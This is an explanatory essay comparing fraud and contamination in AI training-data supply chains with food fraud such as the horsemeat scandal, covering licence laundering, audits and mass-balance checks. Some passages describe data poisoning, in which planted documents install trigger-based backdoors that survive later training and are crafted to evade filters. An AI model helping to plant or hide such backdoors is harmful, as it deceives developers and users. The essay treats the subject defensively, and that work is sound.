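# Provenance fraud and contamination in AI training data supply chains

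## How training data reaches a model, and how food fraud compares

Training data is the material an AI model learns from. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, most of it is text, such as web pages, books, computer code, and questions with worked answers. AI developers copy this material from websites, license it from publishers, commission it from paid workers, and generate it with existing models. Much of it passes through several other people or companies before it reaches the developer, who usually cannot tell from a file alone who they were.

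The *provenance* of data is where it came from, who handled it, and under what permissions. A supplier commits *provenance fraud* by knowingly misstating the origin, authorship or permissions of data in order to sell or use it. *Contamination* is a wider term for unwanted material in a dataset, whether it got there by accident, carelessness or intent. Food regulators face similar problems with meat and honey. They use laboratory tests, supplier audits and, in Britain, a food crime unit set up after the 2013 horsemeat scandal. Their record gives some idea of which controls work. However, no published work seems to develop the comparison in full, so any conclusion about data drawn from food is an inference.

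### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, which is much the larger stage, the model learns to predict each next piece of text in a vast and varied collection. It gets most of its command of language and facts this way. *Post-training* then shapes how the model answers, using smaller and more deliberately chosen material: example requests with good replies, problems whose answers a program can check, and preference data, in which a judge marks the better of two replies. The judge was traditionally a person. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), which traced what went into 15 families of models, found that developers now also use other models as judges.

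How people can check data depends on the stage at which it enters training. A reviewer can judge a set of post-training examples by reading a decent sample, but pretraining data is too large and too mixed for that. Good records of one stage also don't help anyone check the other. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases and gave no credit for descriptions of post-training, because these don't show what the base model learned from.

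### Four routes, and who stands on them

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates data creators, who make the material, from data aggregators, who gather it into collections, and data users, who choose collections and train on them. A company that trains a model on its own records may fill all of these roles, but when the data comes from the open web, people outside the company fill most of them.

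Scraping is perhaps the most common route. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, collects text from public websites. Some developers run their own crawlers. In its European Union summary of the training content for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026 and acknowledges that its crawlers may encounter most forms of publicly available online data. Developers can also start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, or from a dataset that someone else filtered from it. The text may then pass through a website that copied the original page, the archive, and one or more people who cleaned and repackaged the archive before it reaches the developer. None of them sold the developer anything, so the developer has no contract to enforce. Islam and Zaman point out that naming Common Crawl as a source doesn't show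 which material a developer selected or how the developer processed it.

Licensed data comes under a contract. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's 2024 agreement with Reddit and a deal in which the news site Axios provides stories and training data to OpenAI in return for technology and funding for local newsrooms. Such deals can be hard to classify, even for the parties. The EU form asks developers whether they have concluded commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders. In its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, OpenAI ticked "other" instead of "yes" or "no", explaining that it enters broad partnerships that may include access to non-public archives and metadata.

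The licensor on this route is often not the author. For example, Reddit's users wrote the posts that Reddit licenses. Data brokers, who buy and resell collections, can add further steps, though how many is unclear. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the leading AI laboratories have not explicitly confirmed buying from brokers, but that there are multiple allegations and some preliminary evidence that they do. Each step can be counted as a *supplier tier*, where tier one sells to the buyer, tier two sells to tier one, and so on. A licence from tier one covers only the rights that tier one obtained from earlier suppliers.

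Commissioned data comes from people whom somebody pays to write answers, rate replies or solve problems in their field. The developer typically contracts with a vendor, and the vendor recruits the workers, either directly or through subcontractors and online platforms. Public information about this route is thin. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of how much AI companies disclose, treat new human-made data as a category of its own and ask companies what instructions they gave the workers. What the developer receives is the finished text. A worker who pastes in a chatbot's reply has turned commissioned data into generated data with a false label, and the delivery may look exactly the same. (Wan and colleagues also count usage data, which developers collect from the people who use their own products. No outside supplier stands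 on that route.)

The last route is synthetic data, which is generated by models. Anthropic lists it as part of the training data for Claude Fable 5, along with public internet material and public and private datasets. The supply chain of synthetic data includes that of the model that generated it, even when a developer produces the text in its own data centre. Hong and colleagues recorded 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 datasets, models, benchmarks, websites and online services, in chains up to nine steps long.

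In one of those chains, the makers of OLMo 3, an open model, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the restrictive Llama licence. Further up the chain, though, Llama 3.1 had rewritten problems in a mathematics dataset called Big-Math. Another dataset, OpenThoughts3, included those problems, and OLMo 3's post-training used prompts from OpenThoughts3. Whether the Llama licence binds someone who uses prompts that Llama only reworded is a question for lawyers, but the policy of avoiding Llama did not keep its output out of earlier tiers of the supply chain. Commercial models raise a similar difficulty because most providers forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises practitioners to check the generator's licence as carefully as that of any human data the outputs replace. *License laundering* is the general name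 for the loss or replacement of a dataset's legal terms as it passes along, so that later users see permissions nobody granted.

Outsiders can see little of this. Wan and colleagues found that training data is among the topics on which companies disclose least. The companies' average score for overall transparency fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index also changed its questions and added companies that year. Islam and Zaman examined 27 releases of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and five came with an adequate account of how the developer acquired the data. Disclosure does not reliably improve with time. Meta named the data sources for the first Llama model and gave the share of each, but its later reports contain no equivalent breakdown. Hong and colleagues found sources of unknown origin in every model family but one, including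 families whose makers call them fully open. Their counts are probably too low, because they relied on one document per item and stopped tracing whenever they reached a website, an online service or another large model.

### Three problems that need different checks

A claim about where data came from, or whether its use was permitted, can be false even when the data itself is good. A pirated novel contains the same words as a licensed one, so a buyer has to check the claim against something outside the file, such as the rightsholder, the contract further up the supply chain, or records from the time of collection. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US district court found the training itself highly transformative and so a candidate for fair use, but Anthropic could still be liable for how it had obtained hundreds of thousands of pirated books. The company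 settled in 2025 for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work. The dispute was about piracy rather than a supplier's false claims, but it shows how much missing permissions can cost.

Accidental contamination involves no deception. Anthropic noticed that an early version of Claude 4 repeated false statements that Claude 3 had made up, and worked out that its web scrape had picked up Claude 3's output. Hong and colleagues take this case from Anthropic's technical report. Nobody in that supply chain had a motive to hide anything. The remedy is to inspect the content and to ask each creator and aggregator whether it is an AI system, which an honest supplier will disclose if it knows.

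*Data poisoning* is the planting of material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. It can create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors that researchers put into Qwen and Llama models survived further training by later users. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, Sherman (2025) argues that established security practice covers many of the risks to AI data, including theft and leaks, but that access controls and encryption do not adequately deal with poisoning, which calls for ways to filter the data itself. Poisoned text can arrive unaltered through an authorised channel, and the record of which website it came from may be accurate. Poisoning also differs from accidental contamination because an attacker can study the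 filter and write text that evades it.

Checking is difficult because the same finding can have more than one of these causes. Machine-written text in a set of supposedly human answers might come from a cheating vendor, a sloppy scrape or, less likely, an attack. Food inspectors had to sort out much the same ambiguity in 2013.

### The horsemeat case

The *FSAI Horse Meat Incident Survey* (Food Safety Authority of Ireland, 2013) describes extracting DNA from meat products and testing it with the polymerase chain reaction, which copies chosen stretches of DNA until even tiny quantities can be detected. Ten of 27 beef burger products contained horse DNA. Nine had very low levels, but in one burger from the supermarket chain Tesco, horse made up about 29% of the meat, according to Food Law News' *FSA investigation into horse DNA found in some burgers* (2013). The plants concerned handled no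 horse, so officials first attributed the traces to cross-contamination rather than adulteration, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *Food safety authorities update on meat product authenticity scandal*, but cross-contamination could not explain a level of 29%.

The Tesco burger came from Silvercrest, an Irish processor. The frozen meat behind the Irish findings carried Polish labels. In *Statement by Minister Simon Coveney TD on Departments report into mislabelling* (March 2013), Ireland's agriculture minister reported no evidence that Silvercrest had knowingly bought horse. According to FoodNavigator's *QK Meats knew last year about horse meat contamination, finds report* (2013), another Irish firm, QK Meats, bought Polish beef trimmings for €400 a tonne less than Irish ones. It tested 15 consignments, and seven were positive for horse. The first positive came in June 2012, more than six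 months before the public survey. The supplier took that consignment back, and QK Meats did not tell the authorities.

Once other countries began to look, they found a longer supply chain in ready meals. The French Ministry of the Economy and Finance's *Point d'étape sur l'enquête* (2013) traces the meat from two Romanian abattoirs to a cold store in the Netherlands and then to Spanghero, a meat company in southern France. Spanghero sold more than 500 tonnes to a Luxembourg factory of the ready-meal maker Comigel, whose customers included Findus. On paper, the meat instead went through Draap, a trader in Cyprus that had subcontracted the order to a Dutch trader. *Offshore Secrecy*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, found that Draap's sole shareholder was a company in the British Virgin Islands, where owners can stay hidden.

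To Findus, Comigel was tier one, Spanghero tier two and Draap tier three. Each buyer checked the documents that came with its own delivery, and from Spanghero onwards those documents described beef. A buyer who looked one tier back had a matching order, invoice and label. But The Irish Times' *Meat firm has its licence suspended* reported that Spanghero received meat with a label suggesting Romanian beef and an invoice and customs code for horse. The company denied wrongdoing and, according to Just Food, said it had not recognised the code. The French minister also faulted Comigel for accepting non-compliant labels and failing to notice the colour and smell of the thawed meat, so the paperwork seemed sound partly because nobody had examined it closely. DW's *Paris court hands down convictions over horsemeat scandal* (2019) reported that the court convicted four men in April 2019, including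 Spanghero's former director and the Dutch middleman who organised the mislabelling.

Most food fraud is done for profit. Food specialists call substituting or diluting a product for profit *economically motivated adulteration*. In a separate British case, two men went to prison for mixing horsemeat into beef under false labels, which TheJournal.ie reported raised the profit on each package by around 40%.

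### The Elliott Review

The British government asked Chris Elliott, a professor of food safety at Queen's University Belfast, what had gone wrong in the country's food supply. Elliott (2014), in *Elliott review into the integrity and assurance of food supply networks*, made recommendations under eight headings, usually called pillars, which Agriland listed on the day of publication:

- consumers first
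- zero tolerance, even of minor dishonesty
- intelligence gathering
- laboratory services
- audit
- government support
- leadership
- crisis management

Defra's *Government response to the Elliott review* (2014), from the department for food and farming, accepted the review's key principles. It promised a food crime unit, more standardised testing methods, and an anonymous channel for companies to report suspicions, which the QK Meats case shows was worth having. It also promised support for audits that do not rely on paper trails alone, which the Spanghero case shows are not enough, and for making a larger share of audits unannounced.

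### Where data differs from food

Copying data is free and leaves the original in place. A trader who sells the same tonne of beef twice can deliver it to only one buyer, whereas a trader can deliver the same dataset to any number of buyers. A thief can also copy a dataset without removing anything the owner would miss. Each copy can then end up in other datasets, so a developer may receive the same source several times under different names.

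Training also blends a model's sources. It adjusts billions of numbers, each influenced by a great many documents, and no known procedure can sort those numbers back into their sources. By contrast, a laboratory can still detect horse meat in mince.

Unlike meat, text carries no physical trace of its origin. Horse DNA survived mincing, freezing and the making of lasagne, so tests could detect it regardless of the label. A sentence contains the same characters whether an expert typed it, a pirate copied it or a model generated it. Tests of its origin therefore have to rely on statistical patterns in the writing, the behaviour of the trained model, or records made at the time.

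Finally, a tiny number of planted documents can be enough to install a backdoor in a model. Beef fraudsters are paid by the kilo and need volume, which is partly why inspectors could treat a trace of horse meat in a burger as an accident. A data poisoner doesn't need volume, so a trace of contamination in a dataset doesn't offer the same reassurance.

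## Mapping suppliers and finding where fraud pays

A large developer may draw on hundreds of sources, and it can't examine all of them closely. Food companies have the same difficulty with ingredients. They decide where to look with a *vulnerability assessment*, which a data buyer could carry out in the same order:

1. List every source.
2. Identify the supplier tiers behind it.
3. Rate the motive (what someone would gain by cheating), the opportunity (how easily they could do so unnoticed) and the existing controls.
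4. Spend checks where the rating is worst.

### How food companies rate the risk

Food companies already used hazard analysis, which European law requires, to prevent accidental contamination. A company works out where bacteria, for example, could get into its product, and sets controls at those points. *What works to prevent food fraud* (Onarinde, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a review for Britain's Food Standards Agency, concludes from the literature and 16 interviews that fraud may need a different approach, because fraudsters act deliberately and in secret.

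After the horsemeat scandal, the Global Food Safety Initiative, an industry body, recommended that companies gather information along the supply chain, rank their main vulnerabilities to fraud, and write a plan to control them. Large retailers often require their suppliers to do this. British law requires a plan for hazards but, as Onarinde and colleagues point out, has never required one for fraud.

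Honey gives traders both a motive and an opportunity for fraud. *EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector* (Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues, 2023) gives the average price of honey imported into the EU in 2021, excluding honey from New Zealand, as 2.32 euros a kilo. Rice syrup cost 0.40 to 0.60 euros a kilo. A trader who replaces 200 kilos in a tonne of honey with syrup at 0.50 euros a kilo therefore saves 364 euros on goods worth 2,320 euros. The mixture usually still meets the legal limits on composition, because a well-chosen syrup contains a similar mix of sugars to honey.

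By inference, a data buyer should look for the same pattern: a large price gap between the genuine article and a substitute that is hard to tell apart from it. Expert-written answers fit well, since an expert's time is expensive and a chatbot can draft an answer for almost nothing. Pages in a free web archive have no price, so nobody profits by diluting them. But a data poisoner may want to plant material there for other reasons, so the buyer has to rate the motive for poisoning separately from the motive for profit. An illustrative rating might look like this:

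| Source | Motive | Opportunity | Existing controls | Where to spend checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert answers from a vendor that subcontracts | High | High, because a chatbot's text can pass as an expert's | Weak, mostly the vendor's word | Hours, payments, observed work |
| News archive from its publisher | Low | Moderate, because it may include agency or freelance pieces | Contract and public catalogue | Rights to other people's pieces |
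| Text collection from a data broker | High, because copies cost nothing | High | Unknown | The tier behind the broker, before any purchase |
| Public web scrape | Low for profit, unknown for poisoning | High, because anyone can publish a page | Filters | Page addresses and screening of the content |

The rating "unknown" comes from a joint threat assessment by several Nordic countries. Onarinde and colleagues found no such category in the other schemes they compared. It suits data, but a collection whose supplier can't or won't say where it came from belongs with the worst-rated sources, not in the middle of the scale.

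There is little direct evidence that these assessments reduce fraud. Onarinde and colleagues call their evidence base limited and note that it is hard to tell whether a precaution prevented something that might never have happened. They also found that company staff struggle to "think like a criminal" when filling in the ratings. The better argument for the assessments is that a buyer with a limited budget has to choose what to check, and without them would usually check whatever is easiest.

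### Listing the sources

A data buyer's basic tool is the supplier manifest, a list that accompanies each delivery. For each part of the delivery, it should give the origin, collection date, licence, people or subcontractors who worked on it, and any model that wrote or edited it. For web data, the most useful entry is each page's URL.

Amazon's experience shows what can happen when a company lacks those addresses. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sexual abuse material in data it had gathered for AI training (the article also ran in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, 2026). Amazon removed the items before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse that passes such reports to the police. However,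 the reports included almost nothing about where the material came from, and NCMEC told Amazon that it could not act on them. An Amazon spokesperson said the company did not have the necessary details because of how it sourced the data.

The confirmed number was much smaller. In an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said it had made 1,098,047 reports for 2025 and that human reviewers had found 99.60% of them to be false positives, leaving 4,376 confirmed items. Amazon withdrew the other reports and gave NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed items where it could. Amazon could therefore recover at least some of the origins, but only months later.

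Other companies had kept better records. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that their reports contained enough detail for the police to use. The official said there were a handful of these reports, but NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports in 2025 of such material in AI training data, excluding Amazon's.

The missing details also misled the public. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked both for images a model had made and for images they had found in training data. Amazon filed 380,000 of these reports in the first half of 2025. The press and the promoters of a Senate bill took them for reports of AI-generated abuse images, but Amazon said none of them involved AI-generated material.

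### Tracing back through the tiers

European food law relies on one-step-back tracing, in which each company must be able to identify its suppliers and the businesses it supplied. Investigators can then follow the links to the origin, but a false record anywhere breaks the chain, as in the horsemeat case. Processing in another country can also hide the origin. Ždiniaková and colleagues suspected that British firms had processed honey from other countries and re-exported it to the EU.

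A 2023 US Department of Agriculture rule, Strengthening Organic Enforcement, tightened tracing for organic food, including imports. The rule requires containers used to ship or store organic products to carry labels that identify the contents as organic and link them to audit documents (Federal Register, 2023). Certifiers, the bodies that inspect organic businesses, must also trace products back to the previous certified business, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Each certifier still traces only one step back, so a full trace depends on certifiers further up the chain doing the same.

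A data buyer can use its contracts to identify suppliers beyond tier one and set terms for them. A subcontracting clause can require the vendor to name every subcontractor, ask before adding one, and impose the same duties on each of them. A resale clause can require the vendor to disclose who else has bought the same material and to pass on the original terms with every copy. The buyer can then pick a few records at random from each delivery and ask for the full path back to a named worker or an original page. Tracing a few records all the way probably reveals more than tracing all of them back one step, which would miss a false link further up the chain. Scraped data comes without a contract, so the developer has to rely on its own crawl records.

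Even good contracts can miss some supplier tiers. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, suffered a breach in 2026 that began with other companies' software. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a hacking group called TeamPCP attacked Trivy, a security scanner, and through it obtained the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services. In late March the group used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes.

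Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" the attack affected. A second hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, and unconfirmed reports suggested that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Investors seem not to have been deterred. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July Mercor was in early talks to raise money at twice its October valuation.

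These accounts describe theft rather than tampering with training data, but an intruder who can copy a vendor's files may also be able to change them. A supplier map should therefore include the software and online services that handle the data. Sherman likewise counts programming interfaces and software development kits among the components of the AI data supply chain. A map can also show where many buyers depend on one supplier. Mercor's customers included the competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so a single breach may have exposed the training methods of all three.

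### Audits

An audit lets the buyer, or someone acting for it, inspect the supplier's records and working practices. A supplier that knows the date can hide problems beforehand. The US organic rule therefore requires certifiers to make unannounced inspections of at least 5% of the businesses they certify each year. At that rate, if certifiers chose businesses at random, each could expect a surprise visit about once every 20 years, so the deterrent depends on certifiers choosing riskier businesses more often.

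Audits failed to prevent the horsemeat scandal, and Onarinde and colleagues give several reasons why they miss fraud. People rarely cheat while an auditor is watching. Auditors may see their job as checking compliance rather than looking for fraud, and their contracts can restrict what they disclose. Research in Scotland found that auditors tended to check whether a company was following its own written plan, but not whether the plan was any good. They also tended to follow a single paper trail, which a forger can prepare in advance. Scottish officials responded with a method that compares several independent kinds of evidence, such as safety records, production records and accounts.

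An audit right for data needs to cover more than office visits, because expert workers often work from home in several countries and there may be no workplace to inspect. The closest equivalent to a surprise inspection is probably a right to choose a recent day at short notice, see that day's task logs, drafts and payments, and then speak to some of the workers without the vendor present. The contract should also allow the auditor to report suspected fraud to the buyer.

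Records that prove who did the work put workers' privacy at risk because they are valuable to thieves. According to court filings and the hackers' own claims, the files stolen from Mercor included about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. It would be safer for an auditor to view such records on the vendor's system than to take copies.

### Forged certificates

Buyers who can't inspect a supplier often accept a certificate instead. In 2025 Britain's National Food Crime Unit warned the food industry about fraudulent laboratory certificates (Johnson and Quinn, 2025, *National Food Crime Unit*). SALSA's *Alert from the National Food Crime Unit* describes three methods: changing dates or results on laboratory documents, manipulating spreadsheets to hide failed tests, and making fake certificates with the details of closed laboratories. According to an earlier Food Standards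 Agency update, a defendant whose offences included falsifying salmonella certificates was fined £50,830.75.

Shield Safety suggests that buyers look for misaligned dates, signatures or values, get results from the original email or official portal rather than a second-hand spreadsheet, and contact the named laboratory when in doubt. Buyers should look up the laboratory's contact details independently, since a forger can put any telephone number on a certificate. ABC Food Law gives the same warning about other documents, including certificates from third-party assurance schemes.

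Many data suppliers offer SOC 2 reports or ISO 27001 certificates, which are meant to show that a company protects information properly. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates this kind of paperwork, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* reported that Delve's founder denied the allegations.

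LiteLLM, whose library carried the malicious code in the Mercor breach, had been one of Delve's customers. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would get new certification through another company and was looking for independent auditors. Even if the original certificates were sound, a data buyer could have learned little about provenance from them, because a vendor can keep its files secure and still be wrong, or lying, about who wrote them.

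### Mass balance

*Mass balance* is a check that a supplier has not sold more than its declared sources could have produced. A trader who bought 100 tonnes of organic wheat can't honestly sell 120. The US organic rule requires certifiers to run this check at every annual on-site inspection.

The Food Standards Agency's *Appendix 9*, which accompanies the review by Onarinde and colleagues, distinguishes checks on a batch, a whole site and a whole supply chain. The wider checks catch frauds that the narrower ones miss. If a trader uses one invoice to account for two batches, each batch looks fine and only the site total is wrong. If two sites use copies of the same invoice, only a total for the whole supply chain exposes the fraud.

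The raw material for commissioned data is people's time. In a hypothetical example, a vendor delivers 6,000 expert-written chemistry answers in four weeks and charges $50 per answer. It says it used 40 experts, who each worked 15 hours a week for $60 an hour. In a trial that the buyer watched, writing and checking an answer took an hour on average, and the fastest experts needed 40 minutes.

| Step | Invented figure |
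|---|---|
| Declared hours (40 experts × 15 hours × 4 weeks) | 2,400 |
| Answers possible at one hour each | 2,400 |
| Answers possible at 40 minutes each | 3,600 |
| Answers delivered | 6,000 |
| Unexplained answers, even at the faster pace | 2,400 (40%) |

The experts would have had to finish an answer every 24 minutes to write all 6,000 in the declared time. This does not prove fraud, because they may have worked unrecorded hours or the trial questions may have been unusually hard. But the vendor may also have had a chatbot write some of the answers, reused some from an earlier job or used undeclared subcontractors. The buyer should ask for task logs and drafts, and hold back payment for the unexplained part if the contract allows it.

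The vendor might then say that it forgot to count some staff, and that 100 experts worked a total of 6,000 hours. Their wages would come to $360,000, but the buyer paid only $300,000 for the whole delivery. The next step is to ask for payment records, which are harder to invent because a bank or payroll company also holds a copy.

The buyer could have noticed the problem before signing, because an answer that takes an hour costs the vendor $60 in wages and the agreed price was $50. Onarinde and colleagues warn that pressure for low costs and thin margins can encourage fraud in food. A data buyer that sets its price below the cost of honest work creates the same risk.

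However, mass balance has serious gaps. If the 40 experts log their 2,400 hours honestly but paste in 2,400 chatbot answers, the totals still agree. The check is also poor at finding small quantities. An interviewee in the food review described how easily a manufacturer could replace Sicilian lemon when it makes up only 0.05% of a product. In the chemistry example, a 1% allowance for counting errors would leave room for 60 planted answers, so mass balance offers little protection against poisoning.

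Because copying data is free, a vendor could also sell the same 2,400 genuine answers to three developers, each of which believes it has bought exclusive work. Each developer's own calculation would still be correct. To expose the fraud, the buyers would have to compare purchases, and they are usually competitors.

The same arithmetic can work for other kinds of data. A buyer can compare the number of articles a broker offers with the number in the publisher's catalogue, or the pages in a supposed crawl with the crawler's logs.

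### The cost to small suppliers

These checks are likely to cost small suppliers the most relative to their sales, because an audit takes much the same preparation whether a company sells 500 answers or 500,000. Onarinde and colleagues found that separate assessments for accidents, fraud and malicious attack were cumbersome for food businesses, particularly small ones. In interviews for the same review, small businesses seemed powerless against fraud, while some large organisations protected themselves by dealing only with suppliers that could demonstrate good controls. If AI developers did the same, a local archive or a small group of specialist translators might lose its customers to a large vendor. Developers would then depend even more on a few companies, which was part of the problem with Mercor.

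The best reply is to match the checks to the risk and share their cost. A small archive that sells its own catalogued documents may need little beyond a manifest and a few traced records, while a vendor that resells thousands of anonymous answers should expect a full audit. Several buyers could accept the same audit, with the larger ones paying for it. US organic farming rules offer a model for sharing costs. They let groups of producers, typically small farmers, get certified together if they run an internal system to monitor their members. Because the group partly checks itself, an outsider still needs to test some of its members.

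Public bodies can help too. The National Food Crime Unit trained 103 people from the food industry in 2025, nearly half of them from small and medium-sized businesses, and Johnson and Quinn link ten disruptions of food crime to companies' use of a free online self-assessment tool. No comparable service seems to exist for data suppliers. The cheapest help is probably a standard manifest that a small supplier can fill in while it collects the data, since saving a page's address then takes almost no effort and finding it later may be impossible.

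## Tracing licences and permissions back to the source

Suppliers usually fill in the licence column of a manifest by copying the label that came with the data. Someone earlier in the chain may have invented that label or substituted it for a stricter one, and the file would not show this. To learn how it may use the data, a buyer has to trace the permissions back to whoever had the right to grant them.

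### How permissions disappear

Much openly shared AI material passes through Hugging Face, where researchers and companies publish datasets and models, and GitHub, where programmers publish applications that use those models. A typical chain runs from a dataset to a model trained on it, then to an application that runs the model. At each step, the publisher chooses a licence label for the new item, and nothing automatically compares that label with the licences of the items that went into it.

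Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, describe two ways publishers misstate licence terms. In *unknown laundering*, a publisher attaches terms to a model whose training dataset has none. The creators of an unlicensed dataset keep all their rights, but a model trained on it may still carry a label that permits almost any use. Facebook's image model convnext-base-224, for example, has a permissive Apache-2.0 label, although ImageNet-1K, the image collection it was trained on, declares no licence. In *category laundering*, a publisher replaces a dataset's existing terms with different ones. The creators of the dataset wukong100m prohibited commercial use and altered versions, but none of the 89 models downstream of it carries those restrictions.

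If someone replaced a dataset's licence terms, the original licence still exists, so the buyer can read it and perhaps comply with it. If someone invented the terms, there is no original licence, and the buyer has to find the owner and ask for permission.

Neither fault proves provenance fraud, which requires a supplier to misstate permissions knowingly. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that developers who can't satisfy an upstream licence often choose a permissive label or omit the licence. Some application developers may also assume that their own licence overrides the model's.

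### How often it happens

For their July 2026 study, Jewitt and colleagues started with models whose Hugging Face pages name their training datasets. They searched GitHub for applications that load those models and recorded the declared licence at each step. This gave 294,012 candidate chains. They kept 232,270 after removing models that no application used directly and chains with licence wording they couldn't classify. The remaining chains were built from 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.

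In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. Of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8% led to a model with a definite licence, so the gap was often invisible further along. Of the chains whose model had a licence, 24.9% ended in an application with none.

The other 87,639 chains had a declared licence at every step, so the researchers could see whether the terms stayed the same. In 37.5% of these chains, at least one kind of licence dropped out along the way. Survival depended heavily on how much the licence asked of people:

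| Kind of licence | Example | What it asks | How often the label survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0 | Keep the licence text and notices | 95.1% from dataset to application |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA | Release derived works on the same terms | 4.7% from dataset to application |
| Copyleft | GPL | Share the source code of derived software on the same terms | 0.9% from dataset to model, 39.0% from model to application |
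| Machine-learning | OpenRAIL, Llama | Avoid listed uses, such as surveillance | 55.8% from dataset to model, 4.2% from model to application |
| Restrictive Creative Commons | CC BY-NC | No commercial use, or no altered versions | Under 7% from dataset to application |

Among licences that carry obligations, every kind except permissive survived from dataset to application less than 7% of the time. Permissive licences survived 95.1% of the time, but this doesn't show that programmers checked the dataset's licence. They choose MIT and Apache-2.0 by default, so an application's label can match its dataset's even if the application's author never looked at the dataset.

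The chains also overlap. One dataset of Wikipedia text starts 4,849 of them, and only 86 of those keep both of its licences. The percentages therefore measure how often popular material reaches applications without its terms, and are a poor guide to the share of publishers who make mistakes. The overlap helps a buyer with limited time, because a tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained terms that its dataset lacked. ImageNet-1K alone reaches 1,709 applications, so settling its status resolves one link in many chains.

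Most losses happen between dataset and model. Among the fully labelled chains, 23.9% lost a kind of licence only at that step, 5.5% only between model and application, and 8.1% at both. A company that compares its application's licence only with the model's would miss the most common fault, much as food companies that checked only their direct suppliers in 2013 missed the horsemeat.

The study has important limits. It tracks licence labels, which may differ from the legal position. Jewitt and colleagues counted vague entries such as "other" as unlicensed, though some may stand for real licences. A model without its dataset's share-alike label is not necessarily in breach, because it remains unsettled whether a model counts as a derivative of its training data. The study could also cover only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face that declare their training datasets, and the publishers of those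 models might be more or less careful about licences than others.

### Labels with no licence behind them

Even the permissive licences MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause require anyone who passes the material on to include the licence text and the owner's copyright notice. The audit *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) looked for both in 28,724 supply chains where the dataset, model and application were each labelled with one of these licences.

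Of 1,015 datasets, 96.5% lacked the full licence text, as did 95.8% of 4,077 models. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and a notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. This is probably because GitHub users conventionally put a licence file in a project's main folder, whereas Hugging Face users tend to only name the licence in the item's description. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 items from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, seven had both the licence text and a notice.

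Even when a notice existed, developers rarely passed it on. Models included the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases, and applications included the model's in 121 of 2,104. So people keep the permissive labels but mostly ignore the few conditions attached to them.

It is debatable how much a missing licence text matters. In the February audit, Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without the text and notices may fall outside the licence, which would leave the user with no permission. But someone who put an MIT label on their own dataset seems poorly placed to object when others rely on it, and a buyer can ask that person for the missing text. If the person who applied the label never owned the material, the buyer cannot get the owner's help this way.

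Before these two studies, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits AI datasets, had already reported that many datasets lacked licence documentation and that some permissive labels contradicted the terms of the underlying sources. It used the term "license laundering" for datasets that appear on hosting platforms under looser terms than their creators intended. The 2026 studies also traced licence terms into models and applications.

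### Checking one model

The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is a good one for practising tracing licences. It turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, and the July study found it in 1,656 applications on GitHub. It is labelled Apache-2.0, but the February audit found no full licence text with it. Its publishers declare 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms.

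A company that wanted to use the model, or train its own model on the same datasets, could check the permissions as follows:

1. Write down the planned use, including whether the company will sell the product or pass the files on. A licence may allow one use and forbid another.
2. List the training datasets that the publisher declares. If there are none, ask, and treat silence as a risk in itself.
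3. Look up each dataset's licence at its own source instead of relying on the model's label, and save a dated copy.
4. Find out who applied the label, and whether they made the material or had permission from those who did. If the dataset came from another dataset, repeat steps 3 and 4 for that one.
5. Compare each dataset's terms with the model's label and the planned use, and mark every gap or conflict.
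6. For each one, get permission, choose other material, or have a lawyer write down why the company doesn't need permission.

Jewitt and colleagues recommend the core of this procedure, which is steps 2, 3 and 5. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, it would produce a list like this:

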